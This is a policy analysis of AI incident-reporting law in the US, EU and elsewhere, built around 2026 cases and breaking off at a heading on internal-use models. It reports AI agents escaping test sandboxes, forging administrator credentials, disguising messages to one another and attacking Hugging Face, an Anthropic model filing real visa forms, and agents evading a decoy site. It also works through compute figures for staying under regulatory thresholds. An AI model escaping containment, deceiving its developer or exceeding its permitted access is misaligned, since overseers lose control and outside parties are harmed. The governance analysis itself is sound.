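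Other incidents involved unwanted activity without a break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

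By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases agents had broken into systems, while in others they had only posted material that others had to clean up.

### Who found out, and when

The timelines of three cases show how much depends on who notices first.

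| Case | Outside access | First detection | Developer learns of its model's role | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 10 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, mid-August | Mid-August | Late September |
| UK institute's test | Between July 25 and 28 | The institute, July 28 | August 3 | By August 4 |

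Even a very short reporting deadline would have done little for Australia at first, because a deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would not have started for about eight weeks. After that, a deadline such as New York's 72 hours would have required a report in the third week of August. The report actually arrived on September 10.

In the UK case, the institute knew about the activity six days before OpenAI did, but the three state laws place their duties on frontier developers, so outside testers have no reporting deadline. The same is true of the lab that was testing Gemini. In another case, the testing company Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 that a model had attacked a real website that shared its domain name with the test's fictional target. If Irregular had not told OpenAI, OpenAI might not have known about the attack and so might have had nothing to report.

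GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. These disclosures were either voluntary or prompted by journalists' questions. Reports to regulators are mostly confidential, so the reporting laws may still have had some effect that the public can't see.

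### Which words kept the attack out of California's law?

California's SB 53 has no exemption for tests or unreleased models, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided reporting the attack on Hugging Face on those grounds. The main obstacle to requiring a report was the type of harm. The law's incident categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require "death or bodily injury", and Hugging Face lost data, credentials and staff time.

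Without those words, the loss-of-control item would probably have applied. The agents regained forbidden internet access on July 8, and for 11 days they did things that OpenAI had tried to prevent and did not know about, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could still have argued that it never lost control, since it began stopping the tests on July 19, the day its monitoring raised an alert.

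It is unclear whether the item on catastrophic risk applies, which covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three listed routes to catastrophe, and Hugging Face was harmed. If any amount of harm is enough, the remaining question is whether the attack carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that it did, because many companies download models and datasets from Hugging Face, and an intruder with the right credentials might have tampered with them. If the damage itself has to exceed $1 billion, as California's finding that the hack "did not meet the threshold" suggests, the item plainly doesn't apply.

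In July, Arnold and Llerena found every condition of the remaining item, on deception, uncertain to some degree. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI's August account offers some evidence that the agents used deception to get around their developer's controls. They forged administrator credentials and disguised their messages to one another. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reports from an OpenAI conference talk that concealment was not the main problem. Some agents seem to have recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. They did not fully hide their plans, since OpenAI could read that reasoning, but it had far too much of it to check and no reliable alarm.

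The exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" probably doesn't help OpenAI. The test was supposed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that its designers had an attack on a real company in mind.

They considered the last condition, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. An attack with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible actions more consequential. OpenAI weakened this argument a little when it later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". California's attorney general could have quoted that statement in court. But "dangerous" is much vaguer than a material increase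 in the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

There was a respectable case that OpenAI had to report under the deception item, and it was stronger at the end of August than in July. But OpenAI would have had a good defence on at least two of the conditions, and its lawyers could reasonably have advised that it had no duty to report.

All of this assumes the models exceed the 10^26-operation threshold. OpenAI describes the internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may well be on the same side of the threshold.

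### Would New York's repealed definition have caught it?

New York's original RAISE Act would probably have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face if the Act had been in force and the model had met its compute and cost thresholds. The attack fits at least two of the events that the Act listed as safety incidents. One was a frontier model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, and HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not instruct its agents to attack Hugging Face or foresee that they would. The other was the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

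The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. This condition resembles the last one in California's deception item, and OpenAI could have contested it on similar grounds. But the New York text didn't require deception or a material increase in risk. OpenAI would have found it awkward to call the attack a warning shot "for us and for the world" while denying that it was evidence of increased risk.

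For the attack itself, the repealed definition might not have made much difference. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face on July 20, so the 72-hour reporting deadline would have been July 23, two days after it told the public. A confidential report would not have come sooner than the public statement, though it could have contained more detail.

The definition might have made more difference in the weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff fixed the immediate security problems, and the tests resumed. If either episode was a critical failure of controls that showed increased risk, the state could have received a report days or weeks before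 the agents reached Hugging Face.

A broader legal definition might have given the team that noticed the problem in May a reason to pass it on, but it could not have guaranteed that anyone would understand its significance. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

The Medicare access would have been a harder case under the repealed text. No user had asked for it either. But getting into a portal for health statistics is weaker evidence of a risk of 100 deaths, so OpenAI could more plausibly have decided not to report it.

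### Did OpenAI have to report to the EU?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but this doesn't settle whether the law required it to. The company also filed a serious incident report about the dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to place that event under any of the four harms in the AI Act's definition. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. The Commission confirmed receiving the wiki report but did not name an article that required it.

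A company has reasons to report an event that may fall below the legal threshold. By reporting, it avoids having to defend a narrow reading of that threshold later, and under the Code of Practice a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI may have reasoned the same way about Hugging Face.

Commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the EU AI Act. According to the published summary of Bastians and Herbosch's article, the attack "was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be". Fischer and Presta link to this article in support of nearly the opposite claim, that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover the attack. They may still be right, but the article's conclusion doesn't support their claim.

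The dispute turns on whether the Act covered the models during the test and whether the attack caused one of the listed harms.

#### Models under test

Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so the exclusion for pre-market testing in Article 2(8) applies, and the duty to report in Article 55 covers only providers of models on the market. Küsters concludes that there is no clear channel for reporting such an event to the AI Office.

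OpenAI's description of the model supports this argument. In its first statement, the company called it a "pre-release model", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first statement, OpenAI contrasted Sol with the pre-release model, which implies Sol was already available. If Sol was on the EU market by July, the exclusion for pre-market testing did not cover it. Sol had a smaller part in the attack, but its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI would have had to argue that Sol's part, taken alone, caused no listed harm.

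According to MLex (2026), it is also unclear how the exclusion's exception for real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had planned no such test. But it would be strange if the Act applied to a company that carefully planned a trial on real systems but not to one whose agents attacked real systems by accident.

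A court could avoid that result by separating the test from the attack. The test was supposed to take place inside OpenAI's environment, and breaking into Hugging Face was not part of it. On this view, Article 2(8) excludes the planned test from the Act but not the harm the agents did elsewhere. This reading seems more sensible, though it isn't explicit in the text.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may still cover models that a company keeps for itself. The argument is most persuasive for an unreleased model that the company uses to provide a service to customers, and less so for a prototype that it uses only for research. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers development, but it can't create a statutory duty for a model that the Act excludes.

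#### The harm and the Commission's guidance

Even if the Act covered the models, the attack would meet its definition only if it caused one of the four listed harms. Fischer and Presta think it arguably caused none. The two most open to argument are harm to property, because responding to the attack cost Hugging Face money, and infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, because the private data the agents obtained may have included personal data.

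Fischer and Presta also note that the Commission has said, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Companies still have reason to follow the guidance because the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules. A company that ignored it could expect questions and possibly a fine, and would then have to persuade a court that the Commission was wrong.

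A court would start with the Act, whose list of four kinds of harm doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Guidance can help explain what "serious harm to property" means, and could reasonably count the cost of responding to an attack, but it can't add a fifth kind of harm. The Commission's position is therefore stronger the larger the measurable loss a breach causes.

OpenAI was right to report the Hugging Face attack, because the attack had a real victim and at least one of the models involved had probably been released. If it had not reported the attack, the company would still have had a serious defence, mainly because the financial harm was limited.

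### What has the AI Office done?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, about three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin. They cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models.

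Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It also reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the break-ins. Constantin repeated this in The Next Web but said the site had not independently verified it. Fischer and Presta wrote in late November that the AI Office had "opened an investigation", but they cited the same Euronews report, so their article doesn't confirm it.

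The Commission can request information from a company without opening a formal case or suspecting a particular violation. It can require documents and answers, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading ones. A journalist can fairly call this "investigating", but it doesn't mean the Commission has accused anyone of breaking the law. On November 24, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have announced formal proceedings against either by early December.

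The Commission has been similarly cautious about the wiki report. It was examining the report but announced no enforcement step. According to Hennis, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a provider must be precise about its planned measures.

The AI Office may learn a good deal from these requests about how the companies contain their models. The answers won't necessarily establish what went wrong at Hugging Face because, as GovAI notes, EU rules do not require an independent investigation. OpenAI voluntarily let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its models' behaviour. GovAI says that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

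### Why didn't older US laws fill the gap?

The main federal hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, long predates AI safety laws. It requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what they were allowed to do. Fischer and Presta explain that this is hard to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. OpenAI's researchers intended to run a contained test, and a model can't be a defendant. The statute also doesn't require anyone to report an intrusion, so even a successful prosecution would not have given the government early information.

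American data-breach laws generally require notification only when someone obtains certain kinds of personal information, such as social security numbers. Most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. These laws also place the main duty on the organisation that holds the data. If the agents had taken users' personal information from Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to notify them, but OpenAI could have remained silent.

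European data protection law has a similar limit. As HSF Kramer explains, an incident can be a personal data breach even if no human attacker was involved. But the organisation responsible for the data normally has to report the breach, and in a break-in that is usually the victim, which may know nothing about the model that attacked it.

A developer may have different reporting duties when its agents leak its own data. In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to third-party services, and that it was removing user images from hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*. If those images identified people, OpenAI may have had to report a data breach of its own, even if no AI law required it to report its agents' behavior.

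## Should events without harm be reportable, and how do new proposals define them?

Near misses often have the same causes as accidents and are usually more common, so a regulator that hears about them has a chance to act before anyone gets hurt. Aviation is the standard example. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the approach to an airport outside Washington, D.C., and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

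In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems voluntarily. The reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone and removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

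In May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Other developers presumably heard nothing about it, and models from Anthropic and Google also broke into outside systems that summer. An early warning might have led those companies to check their own tests. But OpenAI knew about the problem and still resumed testing, so a report might not have prevented any of the break-ins.

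*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents. An online summary of the study cites hospital research in which 82 percent of safety events caused no injury, 18 percent caused minor injuries and fewer than 1 percent caused serious injuries.

If AI events followed the same pattern, a law that required reports only after an injury would miss about four in five events. But the summary also gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harm event, while the first figures imply fewer than five. The two estimates must count different things, and neither comes from AI. They support the claim that most events are harmless, but not a particular number.

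Collecting near-miss data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times since October 2021. The records existed before the crash, but nobody had used them to move the helicopter route. A 2026 aviation bill in the U.S. Congress has a section that covers both notification of these encounters and analysis of the data.

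### Would officials receive too many reports?

A regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. Sorting reports by severity could partly solve this problem. In 85 of the 15,214 encounters recorded at Reagan National, about one in 180, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. An analyst who started with those 85 would have had a manageable list and a strong reason to look at the route.

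AI incidents have no physical measurement like distance in feet, so officials need other ways to sort them. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among California's important early choices. The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. That is a reason to keep minor reports and look for patterns in them, even if nobody investigates each one.

Officials could first review reports of agents that are still active or have reached somebody else's computers. Reports of flaws in widely used test software could come next, because other developers may have the same flaw. California's short reporting form would make this difficult, because officials might not learn from it whether the agent had been stopped.

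A law can also reduce the volume of reports by setting different deadlines for different events. For example, developers could have 72 hours to report an agent that enters another company's network, while contained escapes could go in a quarterly summary. Less serious events could be reported voluntarily. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other fields to argue for combining several channels. The 2025 design study also examines voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds.

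### Can a law define a near miss clearly?

"Could have caused harm" is a poor trigger for reporting on its own, because almost any software error could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require a report of every security problem at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, but a law can keep it and still require reports of some events that injured no one.

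American aviation law has a better model, which requires aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of certain listed events, even if nobody is hurt. One is an alert from a collision-avoidance system during an instrument flight, if the crew had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision. Deciding whether the risk was substantial takes some judgement, but whether the alert sounded is a matter of fact. Other listed events, such as a fire in flight, take almost no judgement to identify.

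An AI law could similarly list events that leave a record, such as someone copying a model's weights without permission, or an agent logging in to a computer outside its permitted network. Developers would not have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe before deciding whether to report. But a list covers only the failures its drafters thought of, and few legislators in 2025 would have thought to include agents leaving messages for one another on a dormant wiki.

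### Legal exposure and sensitive detail

A company may hesitate to report a harmless escape if the report could help someone sue it. According to the online summary of the 2025 study, a reporting system can pursue both learning and accountability, but few do. Illinois will do both, since its attorney general will receive developers' reports and sue for penalties.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report candidly and early. Suppose a developer promised in its safety framework to monitor every agent but left one unmonitored, and the agent escaped without doing damage. Under a safe harbour, the state could waive the fine for the broken promise if the developer reported the escape within three days, but still fine developers that conceal escapes. If the agent had harmed anyone, they could still sue.

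The comparison with aviation is weaker here because the reports NASA receives come mostly from individuals, who lose little by describing their own mistakes anonymously, while an AI company has to consider its investors, customers and legal department. Companies could also routinely use the protection to escape fines. The aviation waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and an AI safe harbour would need similar exclusions. It would probably also have to end if a company kept reporting the same failure without fixing it.

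A detailed report about an escape can also serve as instructions for repeating it. A government database of such reports would attract spies, and agents have already shown they can get into a government portal. California has some protections. Developers can submit their reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must also restrict reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know the information", according to the codified text on Counsel Stack.

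But secrecy can leave other developers unaware of a known flaw, as in 1974, when one airline knew about the dangerous approach and the others did not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors", which need not include the public. An agency could warn other developers about a flaw within days and publish a general account after they have fixed it. Removing the company's name would hide its identity less well than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers.

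None of the four objections seems strong enough to justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report. The strongest is that the triggers are vague, because confidentiality and tiers can make a broad reporting duty manageable but don't clarify which events it covers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Of the federal bills, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act most directly changes the definition of an incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (July 2026), the bill keeps the four items in the state laws but removes the injury condition from two of them. "Unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights" and "loss of control" would each be a critical safety incident even if no one were injured. The items on catastrophic risk and deception stay essentially the same.

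*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise says that three of the four triggers require no harm, and it gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights on a Monday and the developer found out that day, the report would be due on Thursday. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report the theft only if somebody later died or was injured.

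The item on weights is a good trigger because a company can usually check its access records to see whether it applies. It may be slightly too wide, since it would also cover an employee who opened the weights without permission out of curiosity, but such cases should be rare and easy to explain. "Loss of control" is much harder to apply, because the summary does not explain the phrase. Requiring injury makes the trigger too narrow, but without that condition the phrase could mean anything from an agent that ignores one instruction to an agent that nobody can shut down.

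The July version also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but apparently not lower them. If Anthropic is right that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the compute threshold, an escape by one of those models would not be reportable, however serious it was.

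The bill's penalties are larger than the states'. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that concealed a theft for 30 days could owe $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million for the whole violation. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This combination makes sense because a broad trigger is more acceptable when a report leads only to questions from officials, who need much stronger evidence to stop a company's work.

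Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill after the Hugging Face attack. That could make the term "loss of control" easier to apply, because if a developer had to specify in advance which computers an agent may reach, anyone could check afterwards whether it had reached others.

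Trahan has since revised the bill, so its incident definition may change too. The July version would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, which targeted laws such as SB 53. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer in December, reported that none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws and that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If states can keep stricter rules, a narrow federal definition would do less damage, though developers would still have to follow both sets of rules.

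### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The other two federal bills rely less on reports of past events. According to Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That rule depends more on how "advanced model" is defined than on how "incident" is. Requiring approval before release would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of it.

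The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, apparently of the proposal announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might notice an escape that nobody had classified as an incident, which would partly avoid the problem of defining an incident. But a few evaluators can't watch every test, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

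The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits the attack on Hugging Face better than any item in SB 53 does, because it depends on what the agent did to an outsider, not on whether anyone was injured. But it could also discourage reporting, because a developer that tells the government about an unintended action would be admitting most of what a victim needs to prove. This strengthens the case for a safe harbour.

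Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag "breaches, hacks, and other incidents". The phrase "other incidents" could cover nearly anything. The day after Michael's assignment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

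### California's order and its November report

Chen reported that OpenAI called in August for California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards". The call is useful political support, but it does not define a reportable event, and OpenAI could still oppose a particular list of such events.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large frontier developers had recently reported. He also asked about placing independent auditors inside the largest developers' labs and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

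In the order, Newsom asked officials to assess whether amendments would be feasible and effective. Only the Legislature can adopt them, so the order did not itself change what companies must report. The request also has two weaknesses as a guide to drafting. First, a definition written to fit the known cases could miss a future case in which an agent behaves differently. Second, the order mentions loss of control but not stolen weights. If legislators changed only what Newsom asked about, a developer could still wait until somebody was hurt to disclose the theft of its most dangerous model.

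On November 18, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report resulting from the order. The Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The governor's office summarised the recommendation as "expand safety incident reporting", alongside verified protocols for shutting models down. Its announcement proposes no wording, so it doesn't settle whether an event without harm would count.

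Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California will probably broaden its definition in 2027, since both governors and OpenAI support stronger rules, but how far it will go is much less certain.

### How the proposals compare

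GovAI's proposal covers the most stages of a model's life. It would include near misses and incidents that a model causes during training, evaluation or internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and proposes a regime only for AI after deployment. That limit looks less reasonable now than it did in 2025, because most of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

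| Text | Which events without harm it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The same deception; unauthorised access to weights or their theft; loss of control | A bill, since revised |
| Newsom's September order | "A range of loss-of-control incidents" | A request for recommendations |
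| California's November report | Wider incident reporting, with no definition in the official announcement | Recommendations |
| Australia's rapid review | Possibly misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents | Accepted; legislation planned for 2027 |
| GovAI's policy brief | Near misses, including those in training, tests and internal use | Recommendations |

In the British Parliament, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the United Kingdom's AI rules.

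All the American proposals that build on SB 53 depend on which models count as frontier models. Matias and Zhang argue that independent incident reporting is urgent for other models too. They say that people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. A near-miss rule for frontier developers would leave out most of these tools, many of which have no large company that could file a report.

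### Testing the FRONTIER wording on a minor escape

In October 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but twice the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts voluntarily.

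This analysis assumes that the agents' model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody was injured and the agents deceived outsiders rather than their developer. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, whether a report is required depends on whether this was a "loss of control". The agents twice got around a restriction that Trajectory had imposed, which is a fair example of losing control. A lawyer for the developer could reply that Trajectory had ordered the agents to persist and could have switched them off at any time.

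Even if the event qualified, Trajectory would have no duty to report it, because it tested the model but did not train it. The developer would have to report it, but only after hearing what had happened. Other testing companies could then learn from the report that an agent may recognise a copied website and look for the original, and they could block the real site's address before their next test. Trajectory and Epoch published that lesson in November, but another company might choose not to.

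The reporting workload depends on how often such escapes happen, which nobody outside the companies knows. If a developer runs 100,000 agent tests a week and an agent gets past a restriction in one of every 5,000, the developer would file 20 reports a week, or 1,040 a year. At ten hours each, the reports would require about six full-time staff, which a company that spends billions on AI can afford. Five such developers would send the government 5,200 reports a year, or about 20 every working day, so a small office could read them all but investigate very few.

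A narrower wording could require a report only if an agent contacts someone else's system after its developer or user has tried to prevent this. The Trajectory case would still qualify. If one escape in 20 met this test, the government would receive about 260 reports a year, or one per working day. But this wording would leave out failures that stay inside a developer's own network, such as the outage that OpenAI's agents caused in early July, days before they reached Hugging Face.

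## Can a developer avoid a duty by staying outside a definition?

A company can try to stay outside a definition, however carefully legislators word it. Compliance arbitrage means arranging a model, a company or a release with the intent of coming under a lighter rule. Suppose two developers each train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. The first stopped there because the model was good enough, and the second because its lawyers advised it to. Neither model is a frontier model under those laws, but only the second developer has engaged in arbitrage. The first has benefited from a gap that nobody planned, as Anthropic seems to have done with the Claude models it trained below the threshold.

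A clause against deliberate avoidance could apply to the second developer but not the first, even if their models were equally dangerous. It would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders rarely see the relevant figures. A November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. For most of the routes below, there is no public evidence that any developer has used them, though that is only weak evidence that none has.

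### Training below a compute threshold

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that regulators like thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending because, though imperfect, they are easy to administer and predictable for companies. That predictability also lets a company plan to stay below the threshold.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or give a model more computation when it answers. These are technical possibilities, not reported cases of companies avoiding a law.

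The EU has partly closed the first three. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that builds on existing weights must add the compute used to train them to its own total. The fourth remains open, since none of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* surveyed attaches a duty to inference.

Distillation is an easier route, because of what the guidelines leave out of the total:

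| Computation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

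Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 300-billion-parameter model uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, combining the best of that text with other material. Writing the text takes 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, and the training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24. The total is 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, because the 2.7 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model don't count. If the developer published the synthetic text, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, but competitors could then train on the text too.

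The guidelines also accept estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reported 9.6 × 10^24 in good faith might really have used about 1.25 × 10^25.

In the EU, staying below the compute threshold avoids only the presumption of systemic risk and the automatic duty to notify the Commission. A model that matches the most advanced ones belongs to the regulated class whatever its compute, but someone has to identify it. The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. On that reading, a company's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model would keep the parent's status. However, the parent's compute is excluded from the distilled model's total, which suggests the opposite, and the guidelines don't resolve the conflict. The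 same-model argument would not apply if a competitor did the distilling.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent backstop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and model reuse could keep capable models below regulatory thresholds, but this argument is also theoretical. Anthropic's figures are the best evidence that capable models do fall below 10^26 operations. The company doesn't appear to be avoiding regulation, since it published the figures itself, attributes them to efficiency and wants a lower threshold.

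The temptation to stay under the EU's 10^25 threshold may be growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Some of their developers will never have had to report to the AI Office before, and they might see a slightly smaller training run as cheaper than compliance.

### Modifying another company's model

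Under the EU's one-third rule, a company can change another company's model a good deal without becoming its provider. Suppose one company modifies the hypothetical model using 8 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated company then modifies the result using another 8 × 10^24. Each uses less than a third of the original compute, but together they use nearly 60 percent of it. The guidelines don't say whether successive modifications are counted together.

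A developer can't avoid responsibility for the result by handing its fine-tuning to a contractor, because the one-third rule applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. The one-third figure is also only indicative. The European Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it could argue that a smaller modification did.

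There is no public evidence that any company has kept a modification small to avoid becoming a provider. Few companies would need to. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion for making a company a provider, and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

### Moving revenue to another company

A developer can't get below the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold by booking sales through a subsidiary, parent or sister company, because the laws also count the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

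The separation would have to be real. For example, a laboratory could license its model for $200 million a year to an independent distributor that earns $2 billion a year from customers. The laboratory would stay below the revenue threshold, and the distributor would not be a frontier developer because it trained nothing. But the laboratory would have given up $1.8 billion a year to avoid publishing a safety framework and risking fines of $1 million per violation, and it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

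This route seems implausible as a deliberate strategy, and there is no public sign of anyone using it. A more realistic gap is that an investor's revenue doesn't count if the investor doesn't control the laboratory, even if that investor is a technology company with $100 billion in revenue and a large minority stake.

### Using a model only internally

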